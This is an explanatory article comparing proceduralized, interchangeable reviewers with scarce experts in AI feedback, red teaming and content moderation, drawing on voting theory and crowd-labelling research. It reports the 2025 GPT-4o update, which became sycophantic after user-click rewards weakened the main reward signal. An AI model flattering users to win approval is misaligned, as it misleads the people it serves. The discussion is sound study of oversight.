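# Should AI Oversight Pipelines Be Built for Interchangeable Reviewers or Scarce Experts?

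## What does it mean to make a reviewer interchangeable?

AI companies and online platforms pay reviewers to pick the better of a chatbot's answers, decide whether a post may stay on a platform, or look for ways to make a model misbehave before the public finds them. An oversight pipeline is the sequence of steps by which people or machines check such outputs or posts and act on what they find.

A reviewer is interchangeable if a newcomer with the same rules can take over their work. To make reviewers interchangeable, a company writes down most of the judgement, as criteria or decision trees, until almost anyone can do the work after short training. This is called proceduralized review. The alternative is to rely on scarce experts, whose judgement rests on long training or experience and whom the company can't replace quickly.

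### Three jobs

One kind of review is comparing answers. Companies collect these comparisons for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people's judgements favour. In *Lecture 8* of his course on training language models, Nathan Lambert gives a toy example with two answers about the capital of France. One is "Paris." and the other adds that the city has been the capital since 987 and has the Eiffel Tower. The annotator in the example prefers the longer answer, but plenty of people would prefer the shorter one. Lambert also offers two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, where there is no correct choice.

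A moderator's task is closer to making a ruling. In August 2021 an Indigenous North American artist posted on Facebook a picture of a wampum belt, a traditional art form in which woven shells record stories and agreements. The belt's images alluded to the discovery of unmarked graves at a former residential school for Indigenous children in British Columbia, Canada. Meta, Facebook's owner, removed the post as hate speech. The Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions, overturned the removal because the hate speech policy makes allowances for posts that raise awareness of historic crimes. Meta had also concluded on a second look that the removal was a mistake, according to its *Oversight Board Selects Case Regarding a Post Depicting Indigenous Artwork*. The first decision was wrong even though the policy covered the case.

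The third job is red teaming, which means searching for ways a system fails or causes harm. A tester might describe an obviously terrible business plan to an unreleased model and see whether it praises the plan. That test would have been useful in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said that its hands-on testing before release had not explicitly covered sycophancy, though some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company decided to launch because trials with a small number of users looked good, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

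### How a label becomes behaviour

A moderator's decision applies to one post, whereas a label in RLHF affects everything the model later writes, because the model is trained on it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, gives the classic description of this process. The paper is old for the field, but the basic mechanism it describes is still the one to understand.

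OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. They first wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3, an earlier language model, to imitate them. Next the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's outputs for each prompt. A ranking of four outputs yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36, so a modest amount of human work produces a lot of comparisons. The team used these to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number predicting how much people would like the answer. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the model's predicted chance that a labeller prefers A is

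P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers have equal scores, a labeller has a 50% chance of preferring either one. A one-point lead raises the chance for the higher-scoring answer to about 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the labellers' recorded choices likely. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the language model to write answers that score higher. A penalty for drifting too far from the earlier version limits how much the language model can exploit quirks in the scoring.

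Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. A few dozen contractors had changed how the model behaved for everyone. Ouyang and colleagues noted that the model's new behaviour mostly reflected the wishes of the labellers and the researchers, not broader "human values".

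The same paper contains a fairly direct measurement of interchangeability. The team split the labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers in their training groups and 69.6% of those made by labellers in the held-out group, a drop of less than three points. Screening also made little visible difference to consistency. Contractors who had passed OpenAI's screening test agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a separate group who never took the test agreed 77.3% of the time. These figures show that the labellers had similar preferences, not whether they noticed false statements.

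Preferences are a coarse signal. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert points out that the reward model combines honesty, tone, length and the labeller's own culture into one number. Training then optimises hard for that number. He adds that the chosen answer only has to beat the alternatives shown, so all of them may be wrong. If labellers share a weakness for long answers or flattery, the model can pick it up. Something like this happened with GPT-4o. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, each of which may have been sincere. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company conceded that its changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

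### Who reviews, and how much they may decide

People who argue about reviewers tend to confuse the choice between lay people and experts with the choice of how much discretion to give them. The amount of discretion can change while the reviewers stay the same.

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment on how instructions affect agreement between annotators. It randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20, and every group labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Members of the first group, who were asked "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?", agreed with one another 73.9% of the time on average. Agreement was 72.5% in the group given a short definition of hate speech and 93.7% in the group given detailed guidelines. The gap is wider on Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance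 agreement, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The scores were 0.20 for personal opinion, 0.15 for the short definition and 0.78 for detailed guidelines. The short definition didn't improve agreement, so a company that wants interchangeable reviewers has to write detailed guidelines.

Crossing the two choices gives four combinations, and all of them are in use or easy to picture:

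- A lay reviewer with rules is the familiar platform moderator. Röttger and colleagues mention a 300-page set of guidelines for Facebook moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021.
- A lay reviewer with discretion is the ChatGPT user who clicks a thumb. Nobody tells the user what counts as a good answer.
- An expert with discretion is the OpenAI tester who thought the new model felt off.
- An expert with rules is, say, a doctor who scores a chatbot's medical advice against a rubric, a list of criteria, often with points attached.

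Even when a rubric dictates what to look for, applying it can take a doctor's knowledge. "The answer warns of the dangerous drug interaction" is a yes-or-no item, but most people can't mark it. The rubric lets one doctor replace another, so reviewers are still interchangeable, but within a smaller pool. Röttger and colleagues describe a milder version in research on abusive language, where teams increasingly use annotators with relevant experience because long guidelines are hard to apply without it.

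Discretion also comes in degrees. OpenAI's instructions to the InstructGPT labellers define "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless", with examples, and explain how to trade them off. For the final evaluations, truthfulness and harmlessness usually came first, but labellers could favour a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and outside high-stakes areas such as medical or legal advice. The excerpt that Ouyang and colleagues printed still ends with the instruction to "use your best judgment".

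### Moving the skill somewhere else

The standard word for turning judgement into rules is deskilling, which means redesigning work so that it needs less skill, usually by separating the people who set the rules from those who apply them. *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, Harry Braverman's 1974 book on how managers reorganised factory and office work, takes its main example from Frederick Taylor, the engineer behind "scientific management". A machinist at a lathe had to weigh a dozen variables, including the hardness of the metal, the shape of the tool and the depth of the cut. Starting at the Midvale Steel Company in 1880, Taylor recorded between 30,000 and 50,000 tests over twenty-six years. He used the results to make a slide rule that gave the best combination for each step. His machinists then had to follow instructions based on the experiments instead of their own experience.

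Braverman called this the separation of conception from execution, that is, of planning the work from doing it. He rejected the more common phrase, the separation of mental from manual labour, because managers go on to divide mental labour in the same way. His theory about lathe work therefore also fits people who sit at screens and apply a policy someone else wrote. Taylor's purpose, he wrote, was "to cheapen the worker by decreasing his training and enlarging his output". Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman’s Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) points out that Braverman thought it too crude to say that capitalism makes all work steadily simpler, although readers often reduce him to that thesis.

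A pipeline of interchangeable reviewers still has experts in it, who write the rules the reviewers follow. This work takes skill. Taylor took twenty-six years to make his slide rule, and Röttger and colleagues observe that writing annotation guidelines takes knowledge of the topic and familiarity with the data. They also observe that even extensive guidelines never cover every entry. A single mistake in the rules reaches every reviewer at once.

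All of this assumes that somebody can extract the machinist's knowledge. In *Tacit Knowing*, Michael Polanyi (1962) doubted that such knowledge could be fully extracted: "There are things that we know but cannot tell." This is tacit knowledge, which a person can use but cannot fully put into words or rules. Cyclists, for example, keep their balance without being able to explain how. People also struggle to describe faces they know. British police had a file of 550 facial features from which witnesses could assemble a likeness, but the result was still only one clue among others. Polanyi thought the same was true of medical diagnosis, because students can memorise the symptoms in a textbook but cannot use that knowledge until they have learned to apply it at the bedside.

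Polanyi argued that teachers can pass on a skill they can't fully explain, because pupils who succeed discover by their own effort what the teacher couldn't say. He conceded that studying the parts of a skill can help in training, and that taking a judgement apart deepens it, provided one puts it back together afterwards. So his argument doesn't show that rubrics fail. One has to find out task by task how much of a review depends on skill that, like cycling, can't be fully put into words.

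The OpenAI testers' complaint that the model "felt" off is a good example of tacit knowledge. It also shows why managers find such knowledge awkward. An outsider can't tell a well-founded hunch from a prejudice, and the testers' hunch conflicted with encouraging numbers.

### Artisans and factories

In content moderation, the usual terms for this divide come from Robyn Caplan's 2018 report *Content or Context Moderation?*, which drew on interviews with ten major platforms. Caplan distinguished artisanal moderation, in which a small in-house team decides cases by hand and often writes the policy as well, from industrial moderation, in which one team writes the rules and a much larger one enforces them with the help of automated tools. A third type, community-reliant moderation, leaves much of the enforcement to volunteers, as Wikipedia and Reddit do. Artisanal teams usually had between 5 and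 200 moderators, according to a summary by the Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe, while Facebook was heading for 20,000 and the industrial companies aimed to build a "decision factory". Facebook and Google both started out artisanal, and gave up some attention to context for consistency as they grew.

*We Care About the Internet; We Care About Everything* describes a team near the artisanal end. In 2020, Roberts, Wood and Eadon interviewed 19 members of an in-house team of around forty at a platform they call FanBase. New moderators went through sixty days of onboarding, and they needed a colleague's approval before deleting a very large chat room. The head of policy had founded the team on the idea that "we should all be federal judges", who resolve the case in front of them and also strike down bad rules. The staff once spent an hour or two discussing false election claims in right-wing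 chat rooms, partly because they worried that their own left-leaning politics was distorting their judgement. They reached no real conclusion and ended up warning some individual users.

The moderators had a great deal of discretion, but ten of the 19 had been there for seven months or less. Established moderators handled 500 tickets a week, which leaves under five minutes per ticket in a forty-hour week.

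Large platforms mix the types. *Policy Models*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), describes teams that use simple rules to spot a threat of violence and then a slower artisanal process to decide whether the threat is credible. Passing selected cases to a more expert reviewer in this way is called escalation.

### Agreeing and being right

Reviewers can miss a real problem or raise a false alarm by flagging an acceptable item. The GPT-4o release was a miss, and the wampum belt was a false alarm. A stricter reviewer will usually have fewer misses and more false alarms, so judging reviewers by a single accuracy figure involves an unstated choice about which error matters more.

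Reliability is how consistently reviewers judge. Validity is whether they judge what matters. The two come apart easily. Suppose a platform wants to remove hateful posts, and it tells two reviewers to remove anything that contains a word from a list of slurs. Here are ten invented posts:

| Post | Right decision | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult using a listed slur | Remove | Remove | Remove | Correct |
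| Threat using a listed slur | Remove | Remove | Remove | Correct |
| Hatred in coded slang | Remove | Keep | Keep | Miss |
| Demeaning joke with no slur | Remove | Keep | Keep | Miss |
| Slur reclaimed with pride | Keep | Remove | Remove | False alarm |
| Historian quoting an old poster | Keep | Remove | Remove | False alarm |
| Victim quoting abuse received | Keep | Remove | Remove | False alarm |
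| Holiday photograph | Keep | Keep | Keep | Correct |
| Complaint about a referee | Keep | Keep | Keep | Correct |
| Soup recipe | Keep | Keep | Keep | Correct |

The two reviewers agree on all ten posts, so their kappa is a perfect 1. But they miss half of the hateful posts and remove half of the acceptable ones, as one would expect from tossing a coin.

Many quality checks look for disagreement. Röttger and colleagues argue that under detailed guidelines, disagreement between annotators is a call to action, because either someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate. That is sensible, but two people who faithfully apply the same bad rule won't disagree, so the check misses the problem. The coded slang in the table is a shared blind spot, a type of case that most reviewers in a pool get wrong in the same way. Finding a shared blind spot requires a standard from outside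 the pool.

Somebody has to supply that standard, and on contested questions choosing it is itself a decision. Röttger and colleagues hold that there is no single objective truth about what is hateful. A platform can fill in the "right decision" column based on the purpose of its policy, but there is nothing to put in that column for the two goldfish poems.

### The case for each

The case for interchangeable reviewers starts with volume. YouTube removes about four billion comments a year, according to Verfassungsblog's *The DSA’s Industrial Model for Content Moderation* (2022), an essay on the European Union's Digital Services Act. There aren't enough experts to read them all. Written rules also give two users with the same post a decent chance of getting the same answer. They let outsiders see the platform's beliefs and object to them, and correcting a rule improves every later decision.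 The pipeline also suffers less when staff leave. Rules that a stranger can apply may suit a machine too. *CoPE* (2025) presents a small language model that judges content against whatever written policy a developer gives it.

The case for scarce experts starts with situations the rules don't cover. The same Verfassungsblog essay argues that even carefully drafted rules can't tell a platform how to handle a question nobody foresaw, and in moderation such questions arise constantly. Hate groups change their jargon, and the people they target reclaim old slurs. A joke about eating laundry detergent turns into the Tide Pod Challenge. Somebody has to notice when something is new, and a reviewer whose job is to work through a list has little reason to. Red teaming is mostly a search for unforeseen failures. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update, and the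 warning it did get came from people who couldn't quite say what was wrong.

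## When can many ordinary reviewers replace one expert?

A company that is short of experts can show the same item to several ordinary reviewers and go with the majority. Suppose there are five reviewers and each is right 70% of the time. The panel gets the item right if at least three of them do. If their errors are independent, the chance of that is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

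The three terms are the probabilities that exactly three, exactly four and all five reviewers are right. The 10 and the 5 count the ways to choose which three or which four are right. A majority vote of eleven such reviewers, each wrong almost a third of the time, is right 92% of the time, more often than an expert who is right 90% of the time. With 21 reviewers, the vote is right 97% of the time.

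*Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves Condorcet's result that a majority vote becomes more accurate as an odd-sized panel grows, with accuracy approaching 100%. The theorem's conditions, which *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists, are strict. There must be two options, and every voter must pick one. Voters must be equally competent, better than chance and independent of one another. If they are worse than chance, adding more voters makes the majority less accurate. For example, five reviewers who are each right 40% of the time produce a majority that is right 32% of the time.

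Reviewers' errors are independent only if knowing that one reviewer made a mistake doesn't help you predict whether the next will make it too. Reviewers who never speak to one another can still fail this condition. For example, if a post is written in slang that few outsiders know and one reviewer gets it wrong, the next probably will too.

### The hard tenth

Suppose that 90% of items are easy, and each reviewer judges them correctly with probability 0.8. The other 10% are hard, and reviewers get them right with probability only 0.3, because the obvious reading is the wrong one. A single reviewer is right 75% of the time overall. Here is what happens as the panel grows:

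| Reviewers | Right on easy items | Right on hard items | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 30.0% | 75.0% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 16.3% | 86.4% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 7.8% | 89.7% |
| 19 | 99.8% | 3.3% | 90.2% |
| 51 | 100.0% | 0.1% | 90.0% |

Overall accuracy peaks less than a point above 90%, with 19 reviewers, and then falls back towards 90%. Larger panels do worse on the hard items. A single reviewer gets three in ten of them right, but because most reviewers get them wrong, the majority vote of a large panel is almost always wrong. If the hard tenth consists of hateful posts in coded language, a platform with 51 reviewers per post will miss almost all of them while its overall accuracy stays at about 90%.

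*Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds*, by Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos, shows the same pattern with simulations and mathematical analysis. It examines whether real committees, which rarely exceed 40 members, should be larger, and finds that often they should not. According to the Santa Fe Institute, small groups can beat large ones under majority vote when they face mostly easy questions and a few difficult ones.

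The vote count may not show which items are hard. With 19 reviewers, a typical easy item gets about 15 votes for the right answer and a typical hard item gets about 13 votes for the wrong one, so both appear to have a comfortable majority.

Correlated errors also make panels disagree less often. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) reports a simulation with 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, in which a panel counts as split if at least two advisers are on each side. Independent advisers would split on about 95% of items. When the hidden variable behind their errors had a correlation of 0.5, they split on only 63%. A company that sends split votes to an expert would therefore send fewer items when its panel was less trustworthy.

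### How many reviewers is a panel worth?

There is a simple formula for how much correlation costs. Score each vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and call the variance of a single vote v. The average of n independent votes has variance v/n, which is why more votes mean less noise. If every pair of votes has correlation r, the variance of the average is larger:

v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The effective number of reviewers is the number of independent reviewers whose average would be equally noisy. Setting the expression above equal to v divided by that number gives

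effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If reviewers' errors have correlation r, then n reviewers are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Twenty reviewers are equivalent to twenty independent ones when r = 0, but to only about three when r = 0.3. Hiring more barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 3.3 in this case. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) derives the formula for groups of AI agents. Much earlier, *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. The correlation can be extreme among AI reviewers. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) measured an error correlation of 0.96 among three AI trading signals, which makes them equivalent to 1.03 independent signals.

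The formula can still overestimate a panel's accuracy. In the example with the hard tenth, the correlation between two reviewers' errors is only 0.12, so by the formula a very large panel is worth about eight independent reviewers. Even seven independent reviewers who are each right 75% of the time would reach 93%, but the actual panel never gets much past 90%, however many people join it. This happens because r is an average over all items, so it can be low even when nearly everyone fails on a small group of them. *Unanimously Bullish* makes the general point that pairwise correlations don't determine how accurate a majority is, even with three voters.

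In proceduralized review, written rules change r. Detailed guidelines made annotators agree far more often in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues. If the rules are good, each reviewer becomes more accurate and the company needs fewer votes per item. If they are bad for some kind of post, the company wastes money paying five reviewers to make the same mistake. Extra votes are worth most when reviewers have some discretion and bring different knowledge and prejudices to the item.

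Companies can also raise r by accident. A bonus for agreeing with the majority gives reviewers a reason to guess what the others will say and to keep quiet about anything unusual they spot.

### Crowds against experts

This leaves open how correlated real people's errors are, and on which tasks. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues ran the classic test in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (2008). They took five language tasks that experts had already labelled and collected ten labels for every item through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online jobs for small payments.

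For one task, workers and six experts scored 100 news headlines on six emotions, such as anger and joy, and on how positive or negative they were overall. Snow and colleagues measured how closely one expert's scores tracked the average of the other experts, then calculated how many workers they had to average to do as well. Averaged over all the scales, it took four workers. Anger took two and surprise took nine. For fear, even ten fell just short, with a correlation of 0.69 against the expert's 0.71. An expert is easier to replace when the experts disagree with each other, as they did on surprise, where their correlation was only 0.46.

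On another task, workers read 177 passages containing the word "president" and chose whether it meant the head of a company, the head of the United States or the head of another country. The majority differed from the experts' answer once, on a sentence about the Egyptian president visiting Libya. The experts' answer was that he ran a company, which the workers correctly rejected by nine votes to one.

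Results were closer on other tasks. When ten workers judged whether one sentence follows from another, their combined answers were 89.7% accurate, a little below the 91% and 96% agreement that earlier studies had found among experts. The whole experiment produced 21,690 labels for $25.82. Even allowing for the workers' poor pay, the price explains why the result was so attractive.

But ordinary English speakers do these tasks every day, and Snow and colleagues chose them because they were natural and learnable. Nobody had written the headlines to trick the workers. Fact-checking is a harder test because people who make up news want readers to believe it.

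*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) compared laypeople with professional fact-checkers on 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. Three professionals researched each article. The laypeople, 1,128 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, each rated 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening sentence, though half of these raters also saw the publisher. The researchers assembled panels with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. When partisans lean towards opposite mistakes, this balance partly cancels out their errors.

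The fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another at 0.62 on average. When laypeople could see the publisher's name, the ratings of a panel of eight correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.58, which was not significantly lower, and those of a panel of 22 correlated at 0.66. Ten ratings cost about $0.90 per article.

The comparison slightly favors the crowd. Allen and colleagues compared the panels with the average of three fact-checkers, but compared the fact-checkers with one another individually. An average is less noisy than the individual ratings in it, so correlations with it tend to be higher. If equally good fact-checkers correlate at 0.62 in pairs, a fourth should correlate at about 0.72 with the average of the other three. That is still higher than the correlation for the 22 laypeople, though they came impressively close after reading only two lines.

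The panels did worst on articles where the fact-checkers disagreed. Allen and colleagues took pairs of articles, one that most fact-checkers had called true and one that they hadn't, and measured how often a panel of 26 rated the true one higher. Panels that could see the publisher's name did so 86% of the time. For large panels, the rate was 90% to 92% on articles where the three fact-checkers agreed and 74% to 78% on articles where they didn't.

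Throwing out the weaker half of the laypeople, such as those with less political knowledge, didn't significantly improve panels of 26. This fits the theory that weak reviewers do little harm if their mistakes are scattered, because scattered mistakes cancel out. But keeping only the stronger half roughly halved the number of people needed to match the fact-checkers' agreement with one another, so it would still save money.

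### Why a similar experiment came out worse

*Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) found a much less encouraging result. Professional fact-checkers and ordinary Americans judged 135 popular articles, selected as they came out, within 72 hours of publication. The ordinary Americans provided 12,883 evaluations, or roughly 90 per article. An article counted as false if that was the fact-checkers' most common verdict. As a benchmark, one fact-checker agreed with the most common verdict of the others 72.8% of the time.

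In Tech Policy Press' *A Modest Ox* (2021), the same team reported that panels of randomly chosen or politically balanced laypeople stayed below 63% with simple voting rules. Panels of people with high political knowledge reached 64%. Machine learning models that used the crowd's answers as inputs reached at most 68%, on a set of articles where the professional benchmark was 69.4%. The professionals had only searched the internet, and the team expected them to do better with their usual methods, which can include phoning the original sources.

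The two studies' percentages can't be compared directly, because Allen and colleagues mostly measured correlations and rankings, while Godel and colleagues counted correct verdicts. But their conclusions clearly differ, and the Tech Policy Press article gives three likely reasons.

The most important difference may be the choice of articles. Godel and colleagues took every article from low-quality outlets known for false stories. Facebook's selection included mainstream outlets, and in unpublished work the team had found that ordinary people judge mainstream news much better. A reader who is unsure about a story can often judge it correctly by trusting familiar newspapers and distrusting unfamiliar websites. That shortcut doesn't help when every story comes from an unfamiliar website and only some of them are false. Godel and colleagues therefore probably gave their panels a much larger share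 of hard items, in the sense used in the example above.

The studies also differed in how old the stories were. Many of Allen and colleagues' articles were months or years old, so the truth about them was well established and some of it had presumably reached the laypeople. Godel and colleagues asked about stories so new that fact-checking organisations often hadn't checked them yet. Platforms that want to stop a false story from spreading have to decide at that stage, so Godel and colleagues' less favourable study is more realistic on this point.

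Finally, Godel and colleagues showed people the full article instead of the headline and opening sentence. They had evidence that this affects people's judgement. More text may not help, because a well-made false article may be more persuasive than its headline. Because the two studies differ in all three ways, comparing them can't show how much each difference matters.

Later research hasn't clearly shown that either professional or community fact-checking is better overall. *Professional and community-based fact-checking show different strengths*, a review of 21 studies from 2022 to 2025, concludes that community checking is faster and easier to scale, but that people generally trust professionals more.

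These experiments suggest that many ordinary reviewers can replace one expert when the information needed for the right answer is already spread among them. English speakers know what "president" means, and many Americans know which newspapers are respectable. But hardly anyone knows whether yesterday's story on an obscure website is true, and asking 90 people instead of one doesn't supply that knowledge.

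### Giving better reviewers more votes

So far every vote has counted equally, which makes sense only if reviewers are about equally good. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) proves that the theorem's conclusion almost surely fails for an arbitrary sequence of independent voters, but is almost certain to hold if votes are given suitable weights correlated with competence. The practical difficulty in setting those weights is finding out which reviewers are competent.

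Snow and colleagues used a small set of items with expert labels. If a reviewer is right on a fraction a of those items, the simplest version of their method gives that reviewer's vote the weight

ln(a / (1 − a))

A reviewer who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, so a single 90% reviewer outvotes five 60% reviewers. A reviewer who guesses at random gets zero. One who is right less than 50% of the time gets a negative weight, so their vote counts as evidence for the opposite answer.

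The full version tracks each reviewer's errors separately for each possible answer, so a "hateful" vote from somebody who flags everything counts for little. For panels of two to ten workers, it raised accuracy an average of 4.0 points on the sentence task and 3.4 points on a task about the order of events. It still relies on the independence condition, because it assumes that once you know the right answer, one reviewer's vote doesn't help you predict another's.

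Expert labels cost money, so other methods are designed to work without them. The oldest, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, starts with an estimate of the right answers and uses it to estimate each reviewer's error rates. It then uses those error rates to improve the estimated answers, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, brought a related method to the paired comparisons used in RLHF. It looks at how reviewers' answers vary together over many comparisons. If their errors are independent, the only thing that can make two reviewers' answers move together is that both follow the truth. Reviewers whose answers move with everybody else's therefore get more weight. (Mathematically, the weights are the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix of the answers.)

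Chhan and colleagues tested the weighted vote on simulated users who compared clips of a simulated walking robot. Most of these users were wrong between 15% and 40% of the time. Across 300 random crowds of 7, 11 or 15 users, the weighted vote beat the plain majority in about 90% of cases, usually by less than four percentage points. The gain was larger when the users differed more in reliability.

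The method also assumes that most of the crowd wants the same thing. In another simulation, 11 users wanted a hopping robot to run forward and four wanted it to jump high. The weights separated the two groups cleanly until the robot learned to do both, which left the groups nothing to disagree about. The weights can help identify a minority, but they can't show whether its members are careless, have different goals or have noticed something everyone else missed.

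Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, build the estimate into the training of the language model itself. REALM treats each label as a mixture. With probability b, the annotator's expertise, the label follows the model's own prediction, and otherwise it is a random pick from the K possible answers:

P(label) = b × P(label according to the model) + (1 − b) / K

Training adjusts the model and every annotator's b together. If someone's labels repeatedly conflict with patterns in the rest of the data, their b falls and their labels affect the model less. Unlike voting, this works even when each item has only one label, as long as there is a record of who labelled what. But Chhan and colleagues note that public datasets of human preferences typically don't include both annotator identities and several people's labels for the same item.

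Ghiasvand and colleagues trained models to recognise personal attacks in Wikipedia discussions, using labels from the 150 crowd workers who agreed most with the correct answers and the 150 who agreed least. The smaller of the two models reached 84.9% accuracy when trained on majority votes, 91.6% with Dawid and Skene's method and 93.5% with REALM. A pool of the best and worst workers is ideal for a method that tells them apart. REALM made no real difference on a dataset whose trained raters were about equally good.

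These methods can fail when most annotators are usually wrong. Ghiasvand and colleagues simulated one annotator who was right 90% of the time alongside two who were right 10% of the time. On a set of four-option science questions, a model trained on all the raw labels scored 35.8%. With Dawid and Skene's method, it scored 26.7%, about chance, because the method treated the two bad annotators' consensus as correct. REALM did better here, at 44.5%, but it also has to infer who is reliable from the labels alone.

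None of this removes a shared blind spot. Suppose an expert who is right 95% of the time, on easy and hard items alike, joins the earlier group of 19 reviewers who are each right 75% of the time. Even if the company knows these figures exactly, the expert's vote has a weight of 2.9 and each ordinary vote has a weight of 1.1. On a typical hard item, 13 ordinary reviewers are wrong and six are right, which gives the wrong answer a lead of 7.7, more than the expert's vote can overturn.

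A separate weight for each kind of item would help. REALM can learn one for each task, but within a task every annotator has a single weight, and Ghiasvand and colleagues leave a version that varies with the question to future work. If a company knew which items were hard, it could do very well with its existing reviewers by reversing their vote on those items, since the 19 get about 97% of them wrong. But somebody has to recognise the hard items first, and a test set of easy ones won't reveal that they exist.

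## What do rubrics and checklists improve, and what do they miss?

A company can ask an expert to write down in advance what reviewers should look for, so that they don't all overlook the same thing. A rubric divides this guidance into separate criteria.

### Three claims on one car

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LexRubric*, present 649 Chinese legal questions with rubrics written by legal experts. One question concerns a car owner with three creditors. B has a registered mortgage on the car. C later received the car as a pledge. D repaired it and is keeping it until somebody pays the bill, a right known as a lien. Who has first claim on the money if the owner sells? An AI model answered D, then B, then C, with reasons, and a second model marked the answer:

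| Criterion | Points earned |
|---|---|
| States that a lien comes from statute and ranks ahead of earlier rights created by agreement | 8 |
| States that B's registered mortgage came before C's pledge, so B ranks ahead of C | 8 |
| States the full order: D, B, C | 10 |
| Cites Article 456 of the Civil Code on liens | 0 |
| Cites Article 415 on mortgages and pledges | 0 |
| Cites Articles 403 and 429 on when each right begins | 0 |
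| Sets out conclusion, legal basis and application clearly | 0 |
| Warns the reader to check the registration records | 0 |
| Penalty: ranks the lien below the mortgage or pledge | 0 (no such error) |

The total is 26. To make questions comparable, Chen and colleagues divide it by the most an answer could earn:

score = (points for criteria met − penalties) / (sum of all positive points)

If the positive criteria added up to 52 points, this answer would score 50%. It gets the law right but names no articles of the code, which would matter to an examiner but perhaps not to a client. The experts decided how much that omission matters when they chose the points, so the marker doesn't have to.

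Writing such a rubric is slow and takes most of the skilled work. The experts first wrote a model answer, then criteria worth between −10 and 10 points. Each criterion had to cover one requirement, have a yes-or-no answer and be checkable from the response alone. Chen and colleagues then tried the rubrics on a large, a medium and a small model from the same family, and re-examined any question where a smaller model clearly outscored a larger one. Three experts worked on each question, and annotating 872 candidate questions cost about $154,000, or $177 each. Having an expert apply a finished rubric cost about $1.50 per question.

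*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) did the same for law and finance on a larger scale, with 182 professionals, 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria. In one task, police in New Hampshire have arrested a man for filming an officer from his own driveway, and his lawyer wants a defence strategy. An answer earns 10 points for citing *Glik v. Cunniffe*, a federal appeals court decision, and 3 for suggesting that the lawyer talk to the prosecutor before filing a motion. It took a lawyer to know that the answer should cite *Glik*, but almost anyone can check whether it does.

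Other experts reviewed the criteria and endorsed 93.9% of them. Akyürek and colleagues also had pairs of experts mark the same answers on 101 tasks, and the experts agreed with each other at 0.589 on the kappa scale. Two AI graders, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, averaged about 0.60 agreement with the experts, and a third, Claude Haiku 4.5, averaged 0.535. So in 2025 an AI grader could already replace one of the experts without making the marking less consistent. But 0.589 is modest for criteria that were supposed to be objective, and two professionals can still disagree about whether a paragraph "explains" something.

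### Why simple formulas often beat experts

There is a good reason to have experts mark criteria and then use a formula to combine their marks. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which reviewed about twenty studies comparing trained professionals with formulas on tasks such as predicting a student's grades or whether a prisoner would violate parole. The formulas did about as well as the professionals or better in all but one study.

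William Grove and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2000 with 136 studies from medicine and psychology. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas clearly won in 33% to 47% of studies and clearly lost in 6% to 16%. The rest were close. *Creation of clinical algorithms for decision-making in oncology* gives an example of clinicians' errors: doctors tend to overestimate how long dying cancer patients will live.

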